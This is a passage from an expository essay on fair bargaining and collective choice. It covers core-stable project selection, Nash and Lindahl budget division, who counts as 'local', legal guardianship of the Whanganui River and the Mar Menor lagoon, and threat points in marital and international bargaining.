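If such payments exist, nobody can object. Suppose the members of a group keep paying for any winners on their new list and offer their whole reserve to each losing project on it that they approve. Every member approves more projects on the new list than among the winners, and a reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each member's payments and offers add up to at least one token. No project on the list receives more than 10 tokens, and the losing ones receive fewer, so the group has fewer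 than 10 members per project and isn't entitled to that many projects.

In the park and harbour example, if six park projects and four harbour projects win, each park supporter can pay 1/7 of a token for each winning park project and keep 1/7. Each harbour supporter can pay 1/5 for each winning harbour project and keep 1/5. Each winning park project then receives 60/7, or about 8.6 tokens, and each winning harbour project receives 8. The supporters of each losing park or harbour project have kept the same amounts in total, so all three conditions hold.

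With seven park projects and three harbour projects, each harbour supporter has only three projects to pay for, so each must keep at least a quarter of a token. Together, the 40 harbour supporters keep at least 10 tokens, which breaks the last condition. They can in fact object, because 40 people can propose four harbour projects.

To find payments that work, Becker and colleagues choose the projects and payments together, using a score that favours even payments. They show that if the supporters of a losing project held 10 tokens in reserve, replacing one of the winners with that project would raise the score. The last condition therefore holds once no swap can raise the score.

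GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the rule and the proof in a long session with the three researchers, who then checked and rewrote the argument. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has also verified that the core is never empty at this quota, so there is little reason to doubt the result, though it is only weeks old.

The proof also uses a version of fuzzy coalitions. Becker and colleagues rule out objections even when residents can join an objecting group by degree and the group can propose fractions of projects. Allowing these extra objections makes a given outcome easier to check. The check takes only linear programming, a standard and fast method, whereas checking against ordinary groups is coNP-complete, like the stability checks for overlapping coalitions.

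The theorem covers projects that each take up one place and ballots on which voters answer only yes or no to each project. The methods in the May paper fail when projects differ in cost, and a weir may cost twenty times as much as a bench.

### Dividing a budget without naming the camps

A familiar rule gives a similar result if the residents divide money between projects instead of choosing 10 winners. Suppose they have €100,000 to spend on the park and the harbour. The 60 park supporters care only about how much the park gets, and the 40 harbour supporters care only about how much the harbour gets.

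Maximising the sum of utilities gives everything to the park. Moving a euro from the harbour to the park takes one unit of utility from each of 40 people and gives one to each of 60. Maximising the product of utilities means maximising

(park's money)^60 × (harbour's money)^40

As with the weighted Nash solution, the shares are proportional to the exponents. The park gets €60,000 and the harbour €40,000.

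These weights come from counting each person once, so nobody had to choose them, as with the two ponds earlier. If the park supporters split into three clubs, or half of them also joined a choir, the division wouldn't change.

The same division can come from a kind of market called a Lindahl equilibrium, inspired by the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl's work on personalised taxes. Kroer and Peters (2025) describe how it works in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*. Everyone gets an equal share of the budget, here €1,000, and faces a personal price for each project. For each funded project, these prices must add up to the full cost, and everyone must want the same spending plan at their own prices.

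If each park supporter pays 1/60 of the park's cost and none of the harbour's, then with €1,000 each they can afford a plan that spends €60,000 on the park. If each harbour supporter pays 1/40 of the harbour's cost, they can afford a plan that spends €40,000 there. All 100 people are then content with the same plan, though they pay different prices for it.

Duncan Foley proved in 1970 that a Lindahl equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions and that its outcome is in the core. Kroer and Peters explain that when projects have no funding cap and each person values every euro spent on a given project equally, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that maximise the product of utilities. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) extends this result to a wider class of utilities, in which projects can complement one another but doubling all spending still doubles everyone's utility.

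In *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020) apply the idea to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a dam or a canal. People buy chances of each outcome instead of amounts of money. In their example, half a town supports project A and half supports project B. Each person has one unit of token money. Their preferred project has a price of 2 and the other has a price of zero, so everyone chooses a fair coin toss.

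Gul and Pesendorfer prove that these equilibria give the same payoffs as a set of bargaining outcomes they call equitable, which includes the Nash solution. The set can be quite large. Suppose two people have to divide a chocolate cake and a peanut butter cake. One likes both equally, and the other is allergic to peanuts. The Nash solution gives them one cake each. Another equitable outcome gives the person who can eat both the whole peanut butter cake and half the chocolate cake, on the grounds that only the chocolate cake was in dispute. The model allows equilibria besides the Nash solution because it adds the limit that a person's chances can't total more than 100%. A later version, *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer 2025), lets people have different welfare weights and connects the equilibria to a weighted Nash bargaining set.

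### When a project can take only so much money

When there is a limit on how much money a project can use, the allocation that maximizes the Nash product may not be in the core. Kroer and Peters give an example that fits the river. Ana, Ben and Carla have €2,000 each. Ana and Ben like a footbridge that can use at most €3,000. Ana also likes a garden, Ben also likes a boathouse, and Carla likes only a playground.

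Maximising the product gives €3,000 each to the bridge and the playground. With utilities in thousands of euros, the product is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. But Ana and Ben have €4,000 between them, enough to pay for the bridge and put €500 each into the garden and the boathouse. That would give each of them 3.5 instead of 3, so the Nash outcome isn't in the core. (If they did this, Carla would have €2,000 for her playground, and the product would be only 24.5.)

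Which result is fairer depends on whose money it is. If each person owns €2,000, the Nash rule takes €1,000 from Ana and Ben because they happen to share a taste. If the €6,000 is a common fund, giving everyone a utility of 3 doesn't seem unreasonable.

Anyone who prefers the core can use a Lindahl equilibrium, which stays in the core even with limits on funding. Until recently, nobody knew how to calculate one efficiently. Kroer and Peters found a method that approximates one as closely as desired, and tested it on data from cities that let residents vote on part of the budget. The hardest case, from Warsaw, had 14,897 voters and 134 projects, and took about 25 minutes including setup.

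However, there can be several equilibria. Suppose Ana and Ben have €1,000 each, and the bridge can use only €1,000. Any split of its cost between them is an equilibrium, including one where Ana pays for all of it and Ben spends his €1,000 on the boathouse. Kroer and Peters's method splits the cost evenly.

The prices also depend on what people say they want. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) mentions Samuelson's concern that people have an incentive to misstate their preferences. If Ben likes the bridge enough to pay for all of it himself, Ana can claim to have no use for it, spend her €1,000 on the garden and still use the bridge.

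### Who these rules leave out

Rules that name no groups can protect only people who are on the list of voters and whose ballots show what they have in common. Suppose 30 of the 100 residents speak a minority language but live in ten neighbourhoods, three in each. They approve only their own neighbourhood's reading room, so each reading room has three supporters. Justified representation guarantees them nothing, because no 10 of them agree on a project. The core doesn't help either, because a group of 30 can propose only three projects, and three reading rooms would please only nine of them. If someone had put one mobile library on the ballot, all 30 might have approved it and gained protection, so a group's protection can depend heavily on who writes the list of projects.

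A smaller group may have no protection. Nine people who would lose their homes are too few to meet the quota, and a yes-or-no ballot can't show that their loss is worse than someone else's inconvenience.

The boundary problem also remains, because someone must still decide who can vote, even though nobody has to decide which voters form a community. The quota depends on the number of voters. If the organisers admit 50 more residents, the quota rises from 10 to 15, and 12 people who agree on a project lose their guarantee.

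In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö argues that denying a vote to people who live several generations from now doesn't violate the all-affected principle, because we can't affect them. A common argument for this kind of claim is that our choices change which people are born. If a town builds a dam, different couples meet and have different children, so nobody alive in 200 years can claim they would have been better off without it. This argument is hard to fault, but it would also excuse leaving those people a poisoned river. That is a reason to think a bargain should take account of what it leaves behind, even if it can't harm any particular future person.

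### Trying several definitions

If people can't agree on who belongs, the organisers can run the bargain under each serious definition and see which results stay the same. For example, under all the previous ways of counting Ben, even the mistaken ones, Ana and Carla each got at least 22.5 units of water, Ben got at least 30 and Dan got at least 24. The four could take these 99 units straight away and argue only about the remaining 21.

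The method is more useful for a group with no agreed membership, such as the "local community" around a wind farm. Suppose the developer offers a fund of €100,000, each person wants only one project, and the fund is divided to maximise the product of people's utilities. Each project then gets money in proportion to its number of supporters.

| Who counts as local | People | Soundproofing | Bus service | Playground |
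|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who can hear the turbines | 200 | €60,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Those who can see them | 1,000 | €15,000 | €60,000 | €25,000 |
| Everyone in the district | 5,000 | €3,000 | €60,000 | €37,000 |

Under every definition, the bus service gets at least €30,000, the playground at least €10,000 and soundproofing at least €3,000. The developer can spend that €43,000 without deciding who the community is. The table also shows that the disagreement matters most for soundproofing, which gets twenty times as much under one definition as under another.

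Averaging the three definitions would settle the whole budget, giving soundproofing €26,000, the bus €50,000 and the playground €24,000. But someone who wanted a bigger playground could raise its average by adding several definitions nearly identical to "everyone in the district". Near-copies hardly change the lowest amount each project gets under any definition, but a single odd definition can lower it sharply. If somebody proposes that only the three landowners under the turbines count, and all three want only a new fence, the other projects are guaranteed nothing.

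So the organisers need a rule for which definitions to try. They could require that someone with a stake in the decision sincerely holds the definition, and that it doesn't count anyone twice. This brings back a version of the boundary problem, but perhaps an easier one, because people who disagree about whether seeing the turbines makes someone local may still agree that it's a reasonable definition.

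Some rules pass part of this test automatically. Gul and Pesendorfer describe three colleagues who must divide three offices, which have a premium desk, a good desk and a standard desk. If the offices are for sale, an ordinary market with equal budgets gives expected utilities of 6, 7 and 5.5. If each colleague has a fixed office and desk upgrades are for sale instead, the same combinations of utilities are possible, but the market has many equilibria. The Lindahl payoffs are the same under both descriptions, because they depend only on which combinations of utilities the colleagues can reach.

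That protects the result from changes in how someone describes the goods, but not from changes in who is on the list. Adding the people who can only see the turbines creates a different bargaining problem, and no rule that gives them any weight will always produce the same result as before.

The developer could still narrow the disagreement by treating the noise as a cost of the project, paying for the soundproofing first and dividing only what is left, as with the small nation's office. People who can hear the turbines would then not need a narrow definition of "local" to get their windows replaced.

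## How can an ecosystem take part when it has no voice and no clear preferences?

People who live near a wind farm may disagree about who counts as local, but each can say what they want. A river can't, and it may not want anything. It also makes no choices from which economists could learn about a utility function, as they can from a household's purchases. It therefore makes sense to ask whether anything can be good or bad for a river before giving it a place in the bargain.

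### Does an ecosystem have interests?

Williams (2025), in *The No Interest Argument and the Rights of Nature*, quotes Lawrence Johnson's 1991 argument that an ecosystem has interests because it has a well-being of its own. Johnson infers this well-being from the ways an ecosystem can suffer harm: it can come under stress, become less stable and less complex, and lose its identity.

Holmes Rolston and J. Baird Callicott defended ecosystems on other grounds. Rolston thought that ecosystems have value because their processes produce and sustain living things. Callicott, who built on Aldo Leopold's "land ethic", thought that people have duties to the natural community they belong to. Both views give reasons to protect a river without assuming that it has a welfare that can rise or fall. But a bargaining rule that multiplies the parties' gains together can include a river only if the river has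 such a welfare.

Harley Cahen objected in 1988 that ecosystems have no goals, and that what look like goals are by-products of what their members do. For example, the number of fish in a river might stay steady from year to year because food runs short and some starve when there are too many, while the survivors eat well and breed when there are few. Each fish is only trying to eat, even though the population may look as if it is aiming for a balance. Williams adds that modern ecologists doubt whether ecosystems keep themselves in balance.

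Under Peter Singer's stricter test, only beings that can suffer or feel pleasure have interests. This rules out the river but not its fish, if fish can suffer. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* objects that people who put the ecosystem first often accept sacrificing individual animals for its sake, but not individual humans. The group sees no good reason for the difference.

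Some philosophers reply that sentience isn't necessary. A plant grows towards the light, and locking it in a dark cupboard seems to harm it even if it feels nothing. But a radiator has a function too, and nobody thinks it has a claim to anything. Moosavi discusses this difficulty, which some philosophers call the Problem of Scope, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Even if biologists could distinguish plants from radiators, Cahen's objection would remain, because the plant has goals that the river as a whole may lack.

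Williams instead replies that universities, companies and states have legal rights although none is sentient. A journalist has a right to protect sources largely because the public benefits from a free press. So the law can make people owe duties to a river even if the reasons for those duties concern something else, such as the needs of future generations. Williams accepts that people would then owe the river these duties because of legal institutions, not because of the river's own welfare.

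This is a good defence of legal rights, but it doesn't give a river or a company a utility function. The case for protecting rivers therefore looks much stronger than the case that they have a welfare of their own, and this affects how a river should enter the bargain.

### Counting the river through what people value

Suppose the river needs 40 of the 120 units to survive. With less, it dries up in summer and the fish die. Suppose also that if the talks fail, an outside company will divert all the water to another valley. (Otherwise a failed negotiation would leave the river full, and no deal could improve on that for the river.)

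The least controversial method is to list only the four people as bargainers and include the value they place on the river in their utilities. Economists use the term existence value for what people would give up to keep something in existence, apart from any use they make of it. Leaving 40 units of water in the river means each person gets 10 fewer. If each of them values the river's survival at more than 10 units, it survives under the Nash solution without anyone representing it.

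But people rarely care equally. Suppose Ana values the river's survival at 30 units of water and the other three value it at 5 each. The total is 45, so saving the river is worth the 40 units it needs. The Nash solution then gives all four people the same utility, 31.25, which means Ana gives up most of the water for the river because she values it most. She gets 30 of her utility from the river, so she receives only 1.25 units of water, while the others receive 26.25 each.

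As with the footbridge, Ana could do better by pretending to care less. If she claimed a value of 26, the total would be 41, which is still enough to save the river, and she would receive 4.25 units of water. If the others also understated their values, the total could fall below 40 and the river would dry up, even though saving it would have made everyone better off.

For larger populations, economists estimate existence value with surveys that ask what people would pay. Respondents don't have to pay, and rich people can offer more than poor people who care just as much. The answers may also barely change with the amount of nature at stake. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

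Defenders of such surveys point out that the questionnaire also described these losses as shares of the bird population, and even the largest was only about 2%. All three may have looked equally small to people who know little about ducks. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it also shows how much survey answers can depend on wording.

The result also depends on whom the surveyors ask. If 1,000 people in a distant city each valued the river's survival at a twentieth of a unit, they would add 50 units to the total, more than Ana and her neighbours put together. Deciding whether to count those people is the boundary problem again, and it is a separate question from whether they should help to pay.

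### The river as a fifth party

Another method makes the river one of the parties to the bargain. If its utility is the amount of water left in it and all five parties have equal weight, each gets 24 units. The river needs 40, so it dries up, and the four people have given up 24 units without saving it.

The organisers could count the river's gains only above the 40 units it needs, much as they treated the small nation's office costs. The river gets its 40 units first, and the five parties share the other 80 equally, which gives the river 56 units in total and each person 16. This keeps the river alive, but if it gains nothing from water above 40, its extra 16 units are wasted.

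A weight of 2 for the river would give it exactly 40 units and leave each person 20. But that weight is right only when the river and four people share 120 units. A fifth person would reduce the river's share to about 34 units, and a dry year would also reduce it.

Perhaps the river's utility should be 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. Any deal that gives it less than 40 units then scores zero, so the Nash solution gives it 40 and each person 20, whatever its weight. That changes if the parties can agree on lotteries. If the river survives with probability p, each person can expect 30 − 10p units, and the rule maximises

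p × (30 − 10p)⁴

The product is largest when p is 0.6. At that value, the four people would get 24 units each on average, and the river would have a 40% chance of drying up. Equal treatment leads to this result if one takes the river's utility function seriously, but few people who wanted to include the river would be happy with it.

### A limit on the agreement

The remaining method keeps the river off the list and restricts what the parties may agree to. They must leave 40 units in the river, and they bargain over the other 80, which gives them 20 each. A lottery can't weaken this protection, because each of its possible outcomes must respect the limit.

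This gives the same result as a weight of 2 only in a normal year. Each cell below shows the river's water, then each person's.

| Water available | Fifth party, weight 1 | Fifth party, weight 2 | Gains counted above 40 | Limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (dry year) | 18 / 18 | 30 / 15 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 12.5 |
| 120 (normal year) | 24 / 24 | 40 / 20 | 56 / 16 | 40 / 20 |
| 180 (wet year) | 36 / 36 | 60 / 30 | 68 / 28 | 40 / 35 |

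With an equal weight, the river dries up even in the wet year. The limit protects the river every time and leaves the people more water than counting gains above 40 does.

Limits can conflict, though. If each person needs at least 15 units to live, the people and the river together need 100, but a dry year provides only 90. The limits don't determine which need should give way. A limit can also be wrong. If the river needs 45 units, everyone can keep to the agreement and still lose the river.

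All three methods require someone to make choices on the river's behalf:

| Method | Measure | Threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through people's values | Respondents, influenced by the survey's wording | Scientists, who tell respondents what the river needs | Whoever decides whom to ask |
| Fifth party | Whoever writes its utility function | Whoever decides where its gains begin | The organisers |
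| Limit | Whoever decides what to protect | The organisers, with scientific advice | None needed |

Scientists can estimate how much water trout need, but they can't determine whether the river should have trout. The limit still seems the best of the three because it requires the fewest choices of this kind and doesn't depend on the river having a welfare of its own. But setting a limit doesn't ensure that anyone will enforce it.

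### Guardians in New Zealand

In 1972, the lawyer Christopher Stone proposed that guardians should be able to represent natural objects in court, as they do people who can't manage their own affairs. Williams quotes his remark that he could judge when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the Attorney General could judge when the United States needed to appeal a ruling. But Stone had presumably already decided that he wanted a green lawn. If a marsh dries out and becomes a meadow, it's less obvious whether someone has harmed an ecosystem or replaced it with another.

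New Zealand gave the Whanganui River a guardian as part of a settlement with Whanganui Iwi, the Māori tribes of the river. The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* explains that the tribes' grievances included the diversion of the river's headwaters for hydroelectric power. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the river a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea.

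Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people, speaks for New Zealand's Whanganui River. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other, but both must act in the river's interests. They manage the river's fund and can take part in official proceedings that affect it. They also act as landowner for much of the riverbed, because the Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 transferred most of the state's share of the bed to the river.

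However, the river doesn't own its water. Nobody needs the guardians' consent to take, dam or divert water, or to discharge into the river, though the permitting authority may decide to treat them as an affected party. Existing permits stayed in force. The guardians can speak for the river in negotiations, but they can't veto a deal about its water.

The Act also limits what the guardians can concede. If they agree in writing to a project as an affected party, the permit authority must still consider the project's effects on the river. This is a sensible precaution because the river can't confirm or reject the guardians' decision.

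*First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (Finlayson and Albert, 2017) named Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira as the first holders of the office of Te Pou Tupua. The Whanganui Chronicle later reported new appointments for another three years after Turia stepped down. The law is still in force, and *Groundbreaking law Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* (Ellis, 2025) reports that it won a global award. The award is good evidence of the law's reputation, but not of any improvement in the river's water quality or flow.

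### Guardians in Spain

Spain went further on paper with BOE's *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre* (2022), which makes the Mar Menor lagoon and its basin a legal person with rights to exist, to evolve naturally, and to protection and restoration. The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon of 135 square kilometres near Murcia, and decades of intensive use have badly damaged it. More than 55,000 people marched to save it in 2019, and a citizens' initiative then led to the law.

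Any person can go to court in the lagoon's name and recover the costs if they win. Three bodies also represent it:

- A committee of representatives has three members from the national government, three from the regional government and seven citizens. It proposes measures and checks whether people respect the lagoon's rights.
- A monitoring commission, whose members the law calls guardians, represents local councils and various economic and social groups.
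- A scientific committee advises the other two and chooses indicators of the lagoon's condition.

More than fifty members of parliament from the Vox party challenged the law. The country's constitutional court, the Tribunal Constitucional (2024), rejected the challenge by seven votes to five. The majority described the law as a move to "moderate ecocentrism" and said that protecting ecosystems strengthens human dignity, because people need a healthy environment for a decent life. It declined to judge whether legal personhood would work better than other tools. The five dissenters thought the constitution protects the environment for the sake of people, and the law left the new legal person's status and rights too vague in their view.

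In *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor*, Plaza Martín (2025) compares the lagoon's crisis to the Hydra, whose heads grew back when cut off, and says that the law has created new problems. One was the delay in setting up the monitoring commission. The law allowed three months, but the commission didn't start work until May 2025, more than two years late.

BOE's *Real Decreto 90/2025, de 11 de febrero* (2025) had set out the detailed rules that February. The members of all three bodies work without pay, and the guardianship depends on grants, donations and any income it earns. The committee can adopt a decision only if a majority of its members vote for it, including at least four citizens and all three representatives of one of the two governments. So two officials, one from each government, can block a proposal that the other eleven members support.

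In December 2025, the committee's president, Teresa Vicente, a leading figure in the citizens' initiative, resigned along with its secretary. La Opinión de Murcia's *El jefe de Demarcación de Costas asume la presidencia del Comité* (2026) reports that they accused the governments' representatives of systematic obstruction. Vicente partly blamed the voting rule, but she still defended the model and said the problem was fixable. The presidency, which rotates every year, passed in January to the head of the national government's coastal office in the region.

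Finding citizens to serve was hard too. La Opinión de Murcia's *Abren un segundo plazo de inscripción para los interesados en participar* (2026) reports that only six valid candidates applied for seven places, so the commission had to reopen applications.

In June 2026 the committee voted to oppose changes that two parties wanted to make to the regional law protecting the lagoon, according to La Opinión de Murcia's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor eleva la presión* (2026). The regional government's members abstained, but the votes of the national government's members were enough to pass the motion. In July the committee mostly asked for information about jet skis, polluted farmland and the aquifer (La Opinión de Murcia, *Acuífero, metales pesados y motos de agua marcan la agenda del Comité*, 2026). In October it again requested information and repeated its opposition to the changes (El Latido, *La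 Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones*, 2026).

The large sums are in the national government's recovery plan for the lagoon, which has a budget of about €675 million, according to La Opinión de Murcia's *El Miteco trasladará a las administraciones 164 propuestas ciudadanas* (2026). So far, the guardianship has given the lagoon a public voice and put some pressure on officials, but it has shown little sign of power to decide how people use the water.

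### Whose interests do guardians serve?

Some critics doubt that guardians speak for nature at all. Williams quotes Mihnea Tănăsescu, who thinks the rights of nature are really about political relations between groups of people. On this view, a guardian is another human party, though one with a stronger claim to sympathy than the others.

The Spanish committee's structure gives some support to the critics' argument. Part of its job is to check whether public authorities respect the lagoon's rights, yet those authorities appoint six of its thirteen members and can jointly block its decisions. In June the national government's representatives voted for the lagoon's protection, but they were defending a regional law, so the vote doesn't show what they would do if their own ministry were at fault.

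The monitoring commission raises a similar worry. Of its eleven seats for economic and social groups, four belong to crop and livestock farmers and one to environmental organisations, though all these members must have a record of defending the ecosystem. According to the law itself, most of the human pressure on the lagoon comes from the surrounding basin, where the farms are. A plan that farmers hate will probably fail, which is a reason to let them negotiate on their own behalf but not to ask them to speak for the lagoon as well.

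New Zealand keeps the two roles further apart. A separate strategy group of up to 17 people has seats for iwi, councils, tourism, farming and other primary industries, conservation, and an electricity company, Genesis Energy. Its members can openly represent different interests, while the two guardians have a legal duty to the river alone. The Whanganui Chronicle described the guardians' office as representing neither the government nor the iwi. The duty can't guarantee that, because the government and the iwi choose the guardians, but it gives others a standard for criticising them.

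Guardians could do the most harm by misreporting what the river needs. Under a limit, a guardian who rents out canoes might claim 60 units instead of 40, which would take 5 units from each person. One who irrigates a field might claim 30, which would give each person 22.5 units and dry up the river. It therefore seems wise for independent scientists to estimate the need and for the guardian to defend it. Spain's scientific committee could make the estimate, since its members are unpaid experts proposed by universities and research bodies.

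Letting anyone sue on the lagoon's behalf also helps, because a captured committee can't keep every case out of court. But two people can then claim to speak for the same lagoon and ask for opposite things, and a judge has to decide what is good for it.

### Streams inside basins

Ecosystems are nested too. A stream lies inside a river basin, which may cross several countries and end in an estuary. Listing each of these as a party repeats the problem with Ben's household and cooperative. If the stream and the basin are both parties, each with a utility equal to the water left in the stream, the six equally weighted parties leave 40 units there instead of 24. Adding the estuary in the same way raises this to about 51, without any new evidence about what the fish need.

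Limits don't have this problem, because water that stays in the stream also flows on to the basin. If the stream needs 40 units and the estuary needs 50 units from the stream, the four people must leave 50 units rather than the combined 90. Only the largest requirement matters, so listing the same need twice changes nothing. This is another advantage of limits over seats when nobody can say where one ecosystem ends and the next begins.

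Each law had to define the boundaries of the ecosystem it covers. New Zealand's Act generally counts tributaries and connected lakes as part of the river, but excludes lakes where ownership of the riverbed is concerned. Spain's law includes 1,600 square kilometres of land around the lagoon and the aquifers beneath it. That legal person contains both the lagoon and the farmland that drains into it, so its guardians may have to favour one part of it over another.

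Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) set out principles that help communities manage shared resources. One, which Cox explains in *Boundaries* (2024), is that both the users and the resource should have clear boundaries. Another is that when a resource is part of a larger system, people should organise in nested layers. For example, neighbours on a stream would settle their own shares, and a wider body would deal with what flows from one stream to the next.

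*Practicing Polycentric Governance* (Bruns, 2018) describes how this can work in Rajasthan, India, where villages share ponds and groundwater. The Foundation for Ecological Security, a charity, helps each small settlement form a body that includes all its residents. Earlier work had shown that groups made up only of resource users could exclude poor, landless people who depend on the commons for fuel and fodder. The settlements then deal with their neighbours and with government agencies, and federations help them share information and resolve disputes.

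One example can't show how well nesting usually works. Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for Ostrom's principles overall. But nobody assigned these institutions to communities at random. Communities that already trust one another may find it easier both to build nested institutions and to look after their water.

Nesting matters because a local limit can't control what happens upstream. Suppose a neighbouring country starts taking 50 units before the stream reaches Ana's valley, so only 70 arrive. After leaving the promised 40 in the stream, the four people have 7.5 units each, and they bear the whole loss from a withdrawal they never agreed to. A basin-wide agreement would have to set how much water crosses the border before the people on each side could sensibly divide their share.

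Neither the Whanganui nor the Mar Menor crosses a national border, so neither case tests whether guardianship would work for an ecosystem that two countries share. If only one country appointed the guardian, the other would probably see the guardian as that country's negotiator. The two countries could adapt New Zealand's system of two nominators, with each country choosing one guardian and both guardians owing their duty to the whole river.

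## Where does a group's bargaining power come from, and what if it has none?

Two countries that share a river will also want to know who gets the water if they never agree. In most of the river examples so far, nobody gets anything without a deal. Suppose instead that Ana could draw 20 units from her own spring if the talks failed, while Ben, Carla and Dan would still get nothing. The Nash solution gives her those 20 units first and divides the other 100 equally among all four, so she gets 45 units and the others get 25 each.

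Chavas and colleagues model how a better fallback leads to a better deal. In their model, negotiation moves in steps, and the person who would pay more to avoid a breakdown makes the next concession. Ana has less to fear from a breakdown because she has her spring, so she can wait for the others to concede.

### Would the group stay together?

What a group would get without a deal is harder to determine because it depends on whether its members would still work together. Suppose that if the talks failed, Ana and Ben could draw 10 units each alone or 30 in total with their shared pump, while Carla and Dan could draw nothing. Ana and Ben's household has a weight of 2, and Carla and Dan have a weight of 1 each.

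If the couple would keep sharing the pump after failed talks, the household's fallback is 30 units, and it gets 75: the 30 plus half of the remaining 90. If they would stop cooperating, its fallback is only 20 units and it gets 70. So Carla and Dan gain 2.5 units each if everyone believes that failed talks would split the couple up. The organisers have to choose one of the two fallbacks, but they may never find out which was right, because the talks may succeed.

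Overlapping groups make this worse. If the household claims the 30 units it can draw with its pump and the cooperative claims the 26 it can draw with its boat, both are counting on Ben, so they can't both be right. A disagreement point should describe an outcome that could happen to all the parties at once, so the organisers can't just ask each group for its own figure.

### Divorce or burnt toast

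Economists have argued about the source of bargaining power most carefully for married couples. In the early 1980s, Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, and separately Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney, treated marriage as a Nash bargain in which the couple divorce if they can't agree. In *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, Lundberg and Pollak (1993) proposed a different threat, which Theodore Bergstrom called "harsh words and burnt toast". The couple stay married but stop cooperating, and each does only what traditional gender roles assign to them.

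The two threats lead to different predictions. Suppose Ana and Ben have 60 units to share. After a divorce, Ana would have 10 and Ben 20. In an uncooperative marriage, each would have 20. The table shows Ana's share and then Ben's, before and after two possible reforms.

| | If the threat is divorce | If the threat is an uncooperative marriage |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 25 / 35 | 30 / 30 |
| A new divorce law moves 10 units from Ben to Ana after a divorce | 35 / 25 | 30 / 30 |
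| A benefit worth 4 units goes to Ana instead of Ben while they are married | 25 / 35 | 34 / 26 |

The last row assumes that Ana would receive the benefit after a divorce under either system. Paying it to her during the marriage therefore doesn't change what either spouse would have after a divorce, but it gives her more to live on while the couple aren't speaking.

Lundberg and Pollak say that such a payment can change who gets what, but need not. For example, if both spouses would still pay for the children's food during a quarrel, Ana might spend 4 units more on it and Ben 4 units less, leaving neither better or worse off. They warn that the long-run effect may differ from the immediate one, because the reform can change the marriage market.

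Britain's switch to paying child benefit to mothers changed what families bought. A bargaining model can explain this even if the switch made no difference to divorced parents, provided it assumes that spouses who fail to agree stay married without cooperating. If the model assumes they divorce instead, it can explain the change only if the switch also affected what one of them could expect after a divorce.

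*Bargaining Power in Marriage* (Pollak 2005) gives two reasons to doubt that divorce is always the relevant threat. Few people would threaten divorce over what to have for dinner. And in some places divorce has been too rare to explain much. England and Wales had about 36 million people in 1911, but fewer than 1,000 divorces a year until the First World War.

Divorce limits the bargain even when it isn't the threat, because neither spouse will accept less than they could get by leaving. If Ana would have 34 units after a divorce, the bargain must give her at least 34, whatever disagreement point the couple use.

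Pollak also argues that wage rates, not earnings, determine bargaining power. A wife who stays at home earns nothing, but her fallback may be good if she could find a well-paid job after a divorce. A husband who earns a lot only because he works long hours gets no extra bargaining power from those hours. For the same reason, the organisers of a bargain shouldn't judge a group's fallback by what it produces now.

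Some threats are hard to carry out. Pollak points out that a wife can refuse to make her husband's toast, but she can't neglect their child without hurting someone she loves. The economist Nancy Folbre calls people in this position prisoners of love. Nurses who won't leave their patients have the same difficulty when they bargain collectively with a hospital.

### What happened when divorce became easier

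Researchers can test the two models using changes in divorce law. Starting in the late 1960s, many American states allowed one spouse to end a marriage without the other's consent. This should help whoever most wants to leave, even in marriages that continue, if the threat is divorce, but it should change little if the threat is an uncooperative marriage.

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers compared 37 places that made this change with 14 other states. They found that domestic violence fell by about 30%, suicide among women by 8–16%, and the number of women killed by their partners by about 10%. Because other research had found only a small, temporary rise in divorces, they concluded that violence must also have fallen in marriages that survived, as the divorce model predicts.

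Later work makes that conclusion less secure. The original method partly compared states that had just changed their laws with states that had changed them earlier, which can mislead if the effects of a reform build up over time. Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham (2022), in *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime*, used newer methods that avoid this problem and found no significant effect on killings, or on suicide once they allowed for other differences between states. They reproduced the fall in domestic violence only with the original method.

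*Don't Leave Me Alone* (Calabresi, 2024) found that physical violence by partners in Mexico rose by 7.2% between five and nine years after a similar reform, with no significant effect earlier or later. One possible explanation is that some men become violent because their wives can now leave. If so, it can be dangerous for a wife to use the better fallback that the law gives her.

The same two threats exist in larger groups. An unhappy region may be able to leave its nation, or it may only be able to stay and obstruct the national government. A law that makes secession easier would strengthen a region that can threaten to leave, but it might do nothing for one that can only obstruct.

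### When the people at home can say no

A nation usually bargains through a negotiator, and people at home may have to approve the result. Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that needing their approval can be an advantage. Suppose two countries have to divide 100 units of water and get nothing if the talks fail. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. But if the first country's parliament will reject anything below 60, the second country can only choose between 40 and nothing, so it accepts 40.

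The organisers must record 60 as the least the first country will accept and 0 as its disagreement point, because it would get nothing without a deal. If they mistook 60 for the disagreement point, the Nash solution would give the country those 60 units and half of the other 40, or 80 in total.

If both parliaments insist on 60, they need 120 units between them and the talks fail:

| | Second parliament sets no minimum | Second parliament insists on 60 |
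|---|---|---|
| First parliament sets no minimum | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 |
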